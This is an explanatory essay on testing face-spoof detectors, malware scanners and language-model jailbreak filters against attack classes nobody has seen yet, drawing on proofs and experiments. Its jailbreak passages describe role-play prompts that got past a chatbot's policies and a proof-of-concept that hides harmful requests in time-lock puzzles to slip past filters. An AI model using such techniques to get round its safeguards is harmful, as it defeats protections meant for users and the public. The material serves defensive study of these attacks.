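# Can defenses be evaluated against attack classes nobody has seen yet?

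## What it means to test a defense against an unknown attack

Spoof detectors protect face and fingerprint sensors, malware scanners protect computers, and jailbreak defenses protect language models, the programs behind chatbots. All three are automatic filters that separate hostile inputs from ordinary ones. Engineers build them from known attacks, either by writing rules or by training a statistical model on examples. Attackers then look for attacks that the rules or examples don't cover.

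An attack class, such as silicone masks or a family of related malicious programs, is a set of attacks that work by a common method. An unknown attack is a class that neither the builders nor the testers of a defense had thought of. Evaluating a defense against one is difficult because testers cannot run an attack they have not thought of. Researchers in the three fields have still produced several kinds of evidence relevant to such attacks, though some kinds are much stronger than others.

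### Three defenses and their errors

A printed photograph is about the cheapest way to attack a face sensor. Speight reports in *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data* that the British consumer organization Which? has tested 208 phones since October 2022, and that a flat photo of the owner unlocked 133 of them. A thief who unlocks a phone this way can read the owner's messages and use the email account to reset other passwords.

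Presentation attack detection (PAD), or anti-spoofing, is the automatic detection of fakes at a biometric sensor. A PAD system uses the camera image or fingerprint reading, sometimes with extra measurements such as depth, to classify each presentation as genuine or an attack. The international standard for testing these systems, ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), has separate error rates for missed attacks, which can let an impostor in, and false rejections, which can lock owners out of their phones. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks of one spoof type that the detector accepts as genuine. A spoof type is a class of fakes made the same way, such as false fingerprints that share a material and manufacturing method but have different ridge patterns. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share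 of genuine presentations that the detector rejects as attacks.

A malware scanner checks a file, or monitors a program as it runs, and either blocks it or lets it through. In early April 2026, attackers used a ZIP file disguised as a customer's screenshot to compromise two support-team machines at DigiCert, a company that issues the digital certificates computers use to recognize trusted software and websites. The technology site Notebookcheck reported that a misconfigured security product on one machine failed to catch the file. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates, and Microsoft gave its Defender scanner a new rule to catch malicious ones, but the rule was too broad and caused the opposite error. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) describes how, after an update on April 30, Defender flagged DigiCert's genuine root certificates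 as a Trojan and removed them from some systems. It also describes how some organizations mistook the alert for a real infection and rebuilt whole systems.

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to help anyway. In an early class of jailbreak, the user asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts that such role-play got past the safety policies of GPT-3.5-Turbo. A defense can screen the user's request, change the model itself, or screen the answer before the user sees it. A missed jailbreak may give someone detailed weapon instructions they could not have worked out alone. A false alarm is a refusal of a harmless question, such as "How to kill a python process", a programmer's question about stopping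 a program (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026).

Studies usually measure misses by the attack success rate, which some compute as a share of attempts and others as a share of harmful goals. If an attacker fails 99 times and then reaches a goal, the success rate for that goal is 1% by the first method and 100% by the second. For false alarms, *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) uses the over-refusal rate, the share of safe prompts that a model wrongly refuses in whole or in part.

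Any of these defenses can catch every attack, including unknown ones, by rejecting every input. Many detectors give each input a suspicion score and reject it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold can only reduce misses and add false alarms, until the detector rejects everything. AV-Comparatives, which tests antivirus products, writes in *Details of False Alarms* (2026) that a high malware detection score is "effortless" for a vendor who accepts enough false positives.

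Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, protected Anthropic's language model Claude with separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. A prototype tuned for robustness refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on the Claude website, which made it unusable as a product. Better classifiers under the same set of rules cut false alarms to about 1.74%, and a version with rules about chemical weapons alone added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a later system.

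Changing a single detector's threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks, but detectors also differ in quality, so one can do worse than another on both. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) put 20 consumer products through 10,000 malicious files. The testers scanned each file, ran whatever the scan had not caught, and counted a miss if the product failed to prevent or undo every change to the system. Panda raised the most false alarms on clean files, 54, and missed 83 malicious ones. Kaspersky raised two and missed three. Among 21 language models, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. A figure for missed attacks therefore means little without the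 false-alarm rate, especially for a defense that its makers advertise as catching anything new.

### New instances, unseen classes and unknown classes

New instances of known attack classes include a photograph of a different person on the same paper, a malicious program with a few bytes altered, and a role-play prompt with a new character. Ordinary machine-learning tests measure performance on new instances, because the training and test sets hold different examples of the same classes. Much product testing is similar. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples at the beginning of February and tested the products in early March with their latest updates, so the average protection rate of 99.79% is for malware that vendors had had about a month to study.

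An unseen attack is a class absent from the training data but known to the people who built or tested the defense. For example, a laboratory that owns silicone masks can train its detector only on photographs and then test it on the masks. If an attack is unknown, the laboratory has no examples of it to test with.

Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues drew nearly this line in a footnote to *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2019). They call an attack type unseen if the algorithm's designers know about it, and could tailor the algorithm to it, but the training data contain no examples. They call it unknown if the designers neither know about it nor have data on it. They then write, "We do not differentiate these two cases and term both unknown attacks," and this looser usage has lasted. Their experiments withhold spoof types from a collection of 13 that they gathered themselves,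 so every attack in them is unseen rather than unknown in the strict sense.

The difference matters in practice because a designer who knows about a class of attack can prepare for it without any training examples. Researchers who knew about three-dimensional masks, for instance, began estimating heart rate from video of the face, which someone who had never thought of masks would have no reason to do.

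In one recent type of spoof, an attacker prints another person's face on a T-shirt, wears it under a jacket, and opens the jacket in front of the camera while hiding his own face with a mask or his hands. Ibsen and Rathgeb (2022), in *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, collected 1,608 such attacks using 100 shirts and found that some leading detectors trained on popular benchmarks did not generalize to them. The best of five methods, a combination of several, had an equal error rate of about 12.5%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it missed about one attack in eight and rejected about one genuine presentation in eight.

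*Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (Ibsen, Ide and colleagues, 2026) then presents a detector for this class alone. It locates the lowest face in the picture and the top of the person, and raises an alarm if the two are far apart, since a real face sits at the top of a body. On the same collection of shirts, it separated attacks from genuine presentations perfectly. The rule is so simple that anyone who had thought of the shirt might have written it years earlier. It would not detect a photograph at head height, so its perfect score doesn't indicate how well it would handle the next type of spoof. Border authorities have also identified face T-shirts as a possible means of attack. An attack is unknown only to particular people at a particular time, and a claim about unknown attacks should specify the people and the time.

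Testers can measure a defense's error rate only on attacks they already have. To measure it on silicone masks, somebody must make or buy the masks, and from then on the class is known. Leaving the masks out of the training data simulates a builder who has never seen them, but the tester still knows about them. An outside laboratory gets closer to testing an unknown attack when it devises a class that surprises the builders, but it can still test only attacks it has thought of.

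Applying such a result to unknown attacks assumes that the next class will be about as hard to detect as the withheld ones. This may not hold, because testers tend to collect the classes they can obtain while attackers keep the ones that work, so the classes in real use may be harder to detect than a laboratory's selection. ISO/IEC's standard includes a warning that error rates from one set of fakes may not apply to another. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of machine learning under attack, describes the same limit in Donald Rumsfeld's terms. Models of attacks rest on "known unknowns", while "unknown unknowns" are unpredictable. Its example of an unknown unknown is the zero-day, an attack through a flaw that the defender did not know of when the attack began.

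### Average and worst-class performance

Even among known classes, a single detection rate can hide what matters most to an attacker, which is whether one type of attack always works. In an example from the introduction to the ISO/IEC standard, testers present ten spoof types to two systems, 100 times each. System 1 stops every attack of nine types but none of the tenth, while System 2 stops 85% of the attacks of every type.

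| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in each of types 1 to 9 | 0 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Misses in type 10 | 100 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Misses overall | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 150 of 1,000 (15%) |
| APCER of the worst type | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, detecting 90% of attacks against System 2's 85%, but these averages apply only to an attacker who uses every spoof type equally often. If an attacker uses type *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and the system misses a share *aᵢ* of that type, the chance of success on one attempt is the sum of *pᵢaᵢ* over all ten types. When every *pᵢ* is one tenth, this gives the 10% and 15% in the table. An attacker who knows the miss rates will instead always use the type with the largest *aᵢ*, and will succeed every time against System 1 and 15% of the time against System 2. The attacker doesn't need to be certain which type is best,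 because System 1 is the weaker of the two whenever more than 15% of attacks are of type 10.

The attacker doesn't need inside knowledge either. By trying each type once, he finds the one System 1 misses within ten attempts, and after that, that type works for him and for anyone he tells. Against System 2, ten attempts have about an 80% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent, but he learns nothing from a success, and the eleventh attempt still has a 15% chance. For this reason, ISO/IEC ranks System 1 below System 2 in a security analysis, unless the operator can keep attackers from using the tenth type, in which case System 1 is better. A guard beside the sensor might be able to do that if the tenth type were a bulky mask, but not if it were a thin film on a fingertip.

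Now suppose the testers had never thought of type 10. System 1 would have scored 100% and System 2 85%, and a thousand more tests on the nine familiar types would have given the same ranking. Reporting each system's worst score instead of its average would not have helped, because System 1 scored 100% on all nine types. The highest miss rate found in a test is a lower bound on the highest miss rate across all classes, because adding a class can raise it but never lower it. The average can move in either direction, depending on which classes the testers add and how many examples they have of each.

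Evidence about attack classes outside the test is therefore indirect and takes several forms. Mathematical proofs cover every attack within a threat model (a statement of what the attacker knows, can do and wants), including attacks nobody has thought of. In held-out protocols, researchers remove attack classes from the training data and use them only for testing. In time-ordered tests, they train on older data and test on newer data, so the new attacks come from real attackers. Other researchers design adaptive attacks against a particular defense, and developers assign red teams, people or programs that try to defeat the system before real attackers do. Researchers can measure the variety of what a red team tries and use statistical methods to estimate how much a search has missed. Operators of deployed systems record which attacks got through. Certification bodies and developers turn some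 of this evidence into formal claims about a product.

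## What can be proved about attacks nobody has seen

Researchers have proved that certain kinds of perfect detector cannot exist and that particular defenses stop every attack in a defined set. Each proof starts from assumptions about what attackers can do and how machines behave. Researchers can check those assumptions only by observation, and what observation can establish in security is limited.

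### What observation can refute

Herley (2016) builds his argument in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* on the fact that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that a system is secure. Being secure means that no future attack will ever succeed. A system that has gone ten years without a break-in could still have one next week, and more years without one would not rule that out. Herley therefore calls the set of secure systems untestable, meaning that nobody can ever observe that a system belongs to it.

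A single successful attack refutes the claim that a defense is sufficient for security, but no number of failed attacks confirms it. The claim that a countermeasure is necessary for security can't be refuted, because a critic would have to produce a system that is secure without it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. For example, Herley had used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but anyone who thinks longer passwords are necessary can always reply that nobody has guessed his yet.

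Even the weaker claim that a countermeasure improves security can be hard to disprove. If people who use it suffer as many break-ins as people who don't, its supporters can still say that it is a backup for when other defenses fail, that attackers were using an easier route, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference. Saying that a filter makes a model safer against future attacks doesn't meet this standard, but saying that it lowers the success rate of role-play jailbreaks does, because a trial with those jailbreaks could show no effect.

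Without such conditions, countermeasures accumulate, because a new attack can justify adding one but nothing can justify dropping one. Herley cites a calculation of what it would take to follow the advice to use a different password for every account. Someone with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to memorize 4,525 random bits, which is like learning the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

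The asymmetry also applies to proofs, because they need assumptions about attackers. A proof that a defense is sufficient assumes that attackers cannot do something, such as factor very large numbers, and a successful attack would show that this assumption is false. Proving that a countermeasure is necessary requires assuming that attackers can do something, such as steal a file of scrambled passwords, and no observation could show that they can't.

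In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot (2017) use a distinction from the philosophy of science between deductive statements, which follow with certainty from axioms, and empirical statements, which generalize from observations and may turn out to be wrong. They criticize the cryptographer Victor Shoup for writing that a security proof rules out all shortcuts, "even ones we have not yet even imagined." They argue that this is true of the mathematical system in the proof, but that attackers face a real system that may differ from it. For example, cryptographers had proved the security of a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers then extracted parts of encrypted messages by sending small pieces of ciphertext and watching how the receiving system responded to errors. The proof was valid, but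 its model left out the differences between error responses.

### Why no virus detector is always right

The best-known impossibility proof in malware detection comes from Fred Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a version of itself, and proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus.

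Suppose that such a procedure exists, and call it D. A programmer can then write a program, CV, that works as follows:

1. CV runs D on CV's own code.
2. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing.
3. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.

If D classifies CV as a virus, CV never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D classifies CV as not a virus, CV infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. D was supposed to be right about every program, so no such procedure can exist. The argument works against any detector, because the programmer can substitute that detector for D.

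The second error is more harmful, however, because it lets a virus through, while the first only raises a false alarm about a harmless program. The proof doesn't rule out a detector that never misses a virus, provided it sometimes rejects harmless programs. Such a detector could reject everything or, less drastically, allow only programs that are on an approved list or written in a restricted language that gives them no means of altering other programs. Cohen concluded that protection was possible only on systems that limit sharing, allow no sharing, or don't allow general-purpose computation, and he thought only limited sharing was practical.

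He also pointed out that any particular virus can be detected. If a virus always puts the number 1234567 on the first line of an infected file, a scanner can look for that number, though the attacker can then change it to 123456. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) recommends aiming for solutions that work well in practice even if none can work in theory. Cohen's theorem sets no minimum on the share of real malware that a scanner must miss, so it is consistent with a scanner that errs on anything from one program in a billion to half of them.

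### Learning from harmless examples alone

A one-class detector might seem well suited to unknown attacks because it needs no examples of attacks. It trains only on genuine or harmless inputs and flags whatever departs from them. Machine-learning researchers study a more general task, out-of-distribution detection, in which a program must recognize inputs that come from a different source than its training data.

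Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out when this can succeed. In terms of attacks, genuine inputs come from one probability distribution and attacks from another that the detector never sees in training. If a share α of the inputs in use are attacks, the detector's overall error rate is

R = (1 − α) · (false-alarm rate) + α · (miss rate).

Detection is learnable for a given collection of possible distributions if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the number of genuine examples grows, and does so at a rate that holds for every distribution in the collection.

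Learning fails if the collection includes cases where genuine inputs and attacks overlap, meaning that the same input could be either. In the extreme case, attacks look exactly like genuine inputs. If 10% of inputs are attacks, the best policy is to accept everything, which gives an error rate of 10%. If 90% are attacks, the best policy is to reject everything, which also gives an error rate of 10%. A detector trained only on genuine inputs gets no information about the share of attacks, so it must use one policy for both situations. If it accepts everything, its error rate in the second situation is 90%, and more genuine examples don't help. Fang and colleagues proved that partial overlap causes the same problem under mild conditions. In an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), they also proved impossibility results for the chance that a detector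 ranks a random genuine input above a random outside one, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. They concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disproved a conjecture from the earlier work by showing that learning can fail even when the distributions don't overlap and the number of examples needed is allowed to vary from case to case. Any finite set of genuine examples fits infinitely many possible distributions. In some of them, the space between two examples contains more genuine inputs, and in others it contains attacks.

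Garov and Chaudhuri also found assumptions that make learning possible. One is a gap between attacks and genuine inputs, with every attack more than some known distance τ from every genuine input. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a genuine training example will then never accept an attack of any class, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the genuine region. If that region also has a known maximum size, the designer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Without such a gap, learning is still possible if the two distributions don't overlap and the density of either genuine inputs or attacks varies smoothly enough.

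The gap is an assumption about attacks, and genuine examples contain no evidence for or against it. The assumption is reasonable for images from an unrelated source, and Fang and colleagues found detection learnable for images that clearly differ from the training images in content and style. Spoofs are different because their makers are trying to close the gap. A better mask produces an image closer to that of a real face, and a well-disguised harmful request reads much like a harmless one. In Herley's terms, a successful attack could at least refute the assumption that attackers cannot get within τ.

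### Limits on prompt filters

Many jailbreak defenses are filters placed in front of a language model, and several recent theorems concern what these filters can achieve. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter runs much faster than the model. This is usually true in practice, because a filter as powerful as the model would be expensive and would raise the question of who checks the filter. The proof also assumes that the filter's designers can query the model but cannot use its internal workings, that the filter lets most innocent prompts through, and that innocent prompts are varied.

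The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which let a sender quickly lock a message that anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to open. An attacker locks a harmful request this way and hides it in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't, so it cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but have not proved it without further assumptions.

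For the proof, Ball and colleagues built a model that looks for these puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they acknowledge that its behavior may be contrived. The theorem shows that no efficient filter can protect certain models, but a particular filter might still protect a model that doesn't decode hidden messages. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses tend to become real ones. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million through a flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network that had once looked like a theoretical curiosity. The researchers also proved a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, even when those filters have more computing time than the model, and concluded that safety has to come partly from inside the model.

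Another kind of defense rewrites a suspicious prompt before the model reads it. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no such rewriter can at once leave every safe prompt unchanged, give similar rewrites to similar prompts, and make every prompt safe. The proof assumes that each prompt has a danger score and is safe if the score is below a threshold. It also assumes that prompts form a connected space, where one can move gradually from any prompt to any other. On the way from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the score must reach the threshold. The rewriter leaves the safe prompts just short of that point unchanged, and since it treats similar prompts similarly, it must leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged too. That prompt's score is not below the threshold, so it remains unsafe.

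Letting through a single borderline prompt is a minor failure, but Bhatt and colleagues also proved that a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through if the danger score rises steeply enough past the threshold. A simple way to avoid this result is to drop the theorem's requirement that similar prompts get similar treatment, as a filter does when it blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one. Bhatt and colleagues list such filters, along with output checks and changes to the model's training, among the defenses their result doesn't cover.

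A broader and more publicized claim is that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST, the US standards institute, announced a proof of this by its scientist Apostol Vassilev in June 2026. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. For any checker, he constructs a true statement about a forbidden prompt that the checker cannot verify, and infers that some forbidden prompts will evade any policy.

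The inference has a gap. The unverifiable statement is that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than a certain length, but a guardrail can block a prompt without any information about how long such programs are. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would let no attack through, even though it couldn't verify the statement either. Vassilev's advice to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails and prepare to recover from failures is sensible, but the evidence for it is the long record of successful jailbreaks rather than the theorem.

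### A guarantee inside a boundary

Some proofs guarantee that a defense will stop attacks nobody has tried, by defining a set of attacks mathematically and showing that every attack in it fails. Randomized smoothing is a well-known example for image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to turn an ordinary classifier into one with a guarantee against small changes to its input, such as pixel changes too faint for a person to notice.

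The method makes many copies of an image and adds random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The original classifier labels every copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. Suppose that the winning label has a probability of at least p₁ and that every other label has a probability of at most p₂. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every image within a distance

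R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

of the original. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9), for example, is about 1.28. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values.

For a spoof detector with two labels, "attack" and "genuine", p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the formula reduces to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁). If σ is 0.5, the radius is about 0.64 when the detector labels 90% of the noisy copies "attack" and about 1.16 when it labels 99% of them "attack".

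The guarantee holds because changing the image by a distance d shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The share of "attack" votes falls most if a flat boundary separates the two labels and the attacker moves straight toward the "genuine" side. It then drops from p₁ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the attacker found the change, so it covers future methods as well as known ones, provided the change stays within the radius. Engineers estimate p₁ from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee has a small probability of error, which they choose.

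The radius is small in everyday terms. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against all changes of size less than 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, each can change by only about 0.0013, a third of one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Brightening the whole picture by one step gives a distance of about 1.5, three times the limit, so the guarantee no longer applies even though few people would notice the difference. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on regions of other shapes, which would cover different changes but would still give no guarantee for changes outside them.

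A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, even if it is wrong. Suppose the detector labels an image of a new kind of mask "genuine" with 99% of the votes. The formula then certifies that small changes to the image won't correct the mistake. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certification procedure this way, measuring an attack's strength by the radius within which the classifier is certain to keep giving the wrong answer. Smoothing therefore offers strong protection against unknown ways of making small changes to an image that the detector already handles correctly, but not against a new material or a printed T-shirt, because nobody has shown that the resulting images lie close to images the detector gets right.

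### How a new attack class gets past a proof

The same thing can happen to proofs about whole systems. The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do). *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) recounts how seL4's developers proved that programs running on it could not read or alter information unless its security policy allowed it. The kernel has 8,700 lines of code, and the proof has about 200,000. It was the first such proof for a high-performance, industrial-strength kernel.

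Four years later, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits a way modern processors save time. When a program reaches a fork, the processor predicts which branch will come next and starts on it early. If the choice of branch depends on a secret, this early work causes small differences in running time, which an attacker can measure to work out the secret. Spectre broke the confidentiality that the proof was supposed to guarantee, though every step of the proof remained correct. The proof covered information flow as seL4's developers had modeled it, and they had not thought to require that running time be independent of secrets. Spectre was an unknown attack for them in the sense used here.

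The missing property is hard to state even after people know about the problem. Forbidding the processor from guessing at forks that depend on secrets would deal with Spectre. Meltdown, another processor attack, requires a different rule, about whether secrets affect which data the processor finds in its fast memory. Future processors may have shortcuts that leak information in other ways, and Böhme notes that a full guarantee would have to cover all of them.

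New attacks can also exploit an assumption that a proof makes. Böhme describes a study of two security architectures for small embedded computers, both with formal security proofs. The researchers identified nine assumptions behind the proofs and found a working attack that exploited each one. These included the assumptions that protected software never touches unprotected memory and that all components use keys of the same size.

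Böhme still sees value in proofs, and he counts seL4 among the most secure systems ever built. He proposes treating a successful attack as a counterexample, much as mathematicians refine a theorem when someone finds a case it doesn't cover. Engineers would prove a system secure and then invite people to attack it. When an attack succeeded, they would find out which assumption, property or rule of reasoning allowed it, correct that as generally as they could, and prove the system secure again. After Spectre, for example, they would add a requirement about timing instead of only patching that leak.

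Herley and van Oorschot hold that no one can prove a real system invulnerable to all attacks. Böhme agrees, but he thinks each round of proof and attack brings the mathematical model closer to the real system. His procedure fits Herley's asymmetry well, since each proof supports a claim of sufficiency and each successful attack refutes one. It is also open to Herley's complaint that countermeasures pile up, because a new attack gives engineers a reason to add a requirement, but nothing in the procedure gives them a reason to remove one.

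Correcting a mistake may also stop undiscovered attacks that depend on it. The procedure doesn't show how many other mistakes remain, because it ends when attackers stop finding counterexamples, which depends partly on how hard they look. Böhme therefore recommends bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. If a company offers a large reward and nobody claims it, customers learn something about what an attack would cost, but not whether one exists.

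## Biometric tests that withhold a spoof type

Certificates for small pixel changes do not cover a new kind of mask, so builders of spoof detectors rely mainly on experiments. In the most common experiment, they withhold one spoof type from training and count how many fakes of that type the detector accepts. Some competitions come closer to testing an unforeseen attack, because the organizers make the test fakes themselves and keep them from the builders.

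### Leaving out one type at a time

Liu and colleagues ran this experiment 13 times on SiW-M, a collection of face videos they published in 2019. It has 660 videos of live faces and 968 of fakes. The 13 spoof types are printed photographs, videos replayed on a screen, five kinds of mask, three kinds of makeup and three partial covers, such as paper glasses. One of the makeup types, obfuscation makeup, hides the wearer's identity instead of imitating someone else's.

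For each test, they trained the detector on 12 spoof types and 80% of the live videos, then tested it on the thirteenth type and the remaining live videos. No person appeared in both sets of live videos. They set one threshold from the training data and kept it for all 13 tests, because a builder facing an unknown attack would have no examples for adjusting it. The detector judged single video frames, so the error rates are percentages of frames.

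The detector, a deep tree network, divides known fakes into eight groups by resemblance. It sorts each frame into one of these groups and applies a classifier trained for that group. The sorting is meant to place an unseen fake among the known fakes most like it.

On average, the detector missed 17.1% of the withheld fakes and rejected 16.6% of live frames. The miss rate varied widely across spoof types, with a standard deviation of 23.3 percentage points. The detector missed no printed photographs and fewer than 4% of the fakes in five other types, but it missed 58.6% of transparent masks and 73.2% of obfuscation makeup. The prints were not easy to detect, because Liu and colleagues had kept only prints and replays that fooled an existing detector.

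To find out why results were so poor for some types, they plotted the features the network had computed for each frame. Live faces lay closest to transparent masks, obfuscation makeup and two types of glasses. This makes sense, because real skin is visible through a transparent mask, and a face under makeup is still a real face. Garov and Chaudhuri's condition for learning from genuine examples is that there is a known gap between attacks and genuine inputs, which is hard to defend for such attacks. Withheld prints, by contrast, landed among the replays and silicone masks that the network already treated as fakes.

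Detectors have improved a great deal since then. Researchers now use an expanded collection, SiW-Mv2, which has 14 spoof types, 915 videos of fakes and 785 of live faces, according to *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators* (2026). In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report that their detector had the lowest average error of those they compared on SiW-Mv2. They start from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and adjust a small part of it to separate live faces from fakes. During training, they also hide 30% of the patches in each image and have the model predict the hidden patches' features from the visible ones.

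Their measure is the mean of the APCER and the BPCER, on which guessing scores 50%. It averaged 3.36% across the 14 types, with a standard deviation of 4.28 points. Liu and colleagues' detector averaged 16.8% on the equivalent measure, though on the older collection. The table gives some results from Yusuf and colleagues' comparison, including those for SRENet (2022) and a 2025 detector that uses a larger version of CLIP.

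| Withheld type | SRENet (2022) | Larger CLIP (2025) | Yusuf and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation makeup | 1.3% | 12.8% | 12.5% |
| Funny eye glasses | 29.5% | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| Impersonation makeup | 24.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Replayed video | 17.9% | 13.0% | 9.2% |
| Printed photograph | 9.6% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Transparent mask | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.9% |
| Mean of all 14 types | 9.4% | 3.9% | 3.4% |

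Obfuscation makeup is still the hardest type for the newest detector. Its 12.5% error rate averages the share of attacks missed and the share of live faces rejected, so the detector could be missing as much as 25% of this makeup if it rejects almost no live faces. But SRENet, the weakest of the three detectors on average, handled the same makeup well and failed on funny eye glasses and impersonation makeup. How hard an attack is to detect therefore depends on the detector as well as the attack, and a builder can't tell from one detector's failures which new attack will defeat another detector.

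### Tuning on the withheld type

If researchers adjust the detector after seeing its results on a withheld type, they use information that a builder facing a new attack would lack, and the final score will probably be too good.

Even choosing a threshold can do this, because finding the threshold that gives an equal error rate requires examples of the attack. On paper glasses, Liu and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 20.5%, slightly worse than the 18.6% of an older detector. With the threshold fixed beforehand, the older detector missed 72.2% of the paper glasses and the newer one missed 17.0%. The newer detector also rejected more live frames, 22.6% against 8.8%, but its average error was still about half as large. The equal error rates don't show this difference, which matters to anyone who has to set the threshold before the attack arrives.

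Liu and colleagues avoided that mistake but used a withheld type, funny eye glasses, to make another design choice. Their network produces two scores for each frame, and they compared four ways of using them on that type. The average error ranged from 19.3% to 31.7%, and they adopted the best method for every test. They then report the same 19.3% in their main results as the error when funny eye glasses are the unseen attack. That result is no longer a clean test, though the harm is probably small, since the second-best method scored 20.5%.

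Yusuf and colleagues save several versions of a detector during training and keep the one that does best on labeled development data from the collection they will test on. They state this as a general rule and don't describe a different one for SiW-Mv2. If the SiW-Mv2 development data included the withheld type, their 3.36% is the result for a builder who already had examples of the attack, even if the detector never trained on them. Withholding two types would solve this problem, because researchers could tune on one and save the other for a single final test.

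Two other leaks are harder to close. CLIP learned from a very broad range of images and text that may well have included people in masks and heavy makeup, so the detector may have learned from masks even when the spoof data excludes them. The spoof types in SiW-M have also been public since 2019, so designers can prepare for them without training on any examples.

### How new the withheld type is

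A leave-one-out score also depends on how similar the attacks left in the training data are to the withheld type. *Face the Challenge* (Baran and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, 2025) used a collection with 11 kinds of attack. Six were photographs printed on glossy, matte or standard paper and held flat or curved, and five were pictures on phone, tablet or computer screens. When one kind was left out at a time, the best of the paper's four detectors had equal error rates from 0.7% (curved prints on standard paper) to 3.3% (a handheld tablet). But when curved prints on standard paper were withheld, the training data still included flat prints on the same paper, which are very similar.

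They then reversed the experiment, training on one kind of attack and testing on each of the other ten. The same detector design had an average equal error rate of 64.5%. Guessing would give 50%, so the detector must often have rated fakes as more genuine than real faces. An average so much worse than chance is odd, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, the increase from a few percent suggests that the good leave-one-out scores depended heavily on the variety of attacks left in training.

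Baran and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz also grouped attacks that produced similar patterns of error. Matte and standard prints formed one group and tablets and computer screens another, while smartphone screens were often grouped with glossy prints. Withholding a whole group would be a harder test than withholding one member of it. Researchers can therefore make the same detector look better or worse at catching unseen attacks by dividing the attacks more or less finely, and they can't tell from the procedure which division matches future attacks.

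If a spoof type is invented after the detectors are finished, their developers at least can't have tuned them to it. For *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues ordered 28 stretchable masks, each printed with a photograph of a face, from a seller on Etsy. To their knowledge, nobody had proposed this attack before. They used an iPhone to film the masks on people and mannequins, then ran the images through five detectors that other researchers had published between 2022 and 2024.

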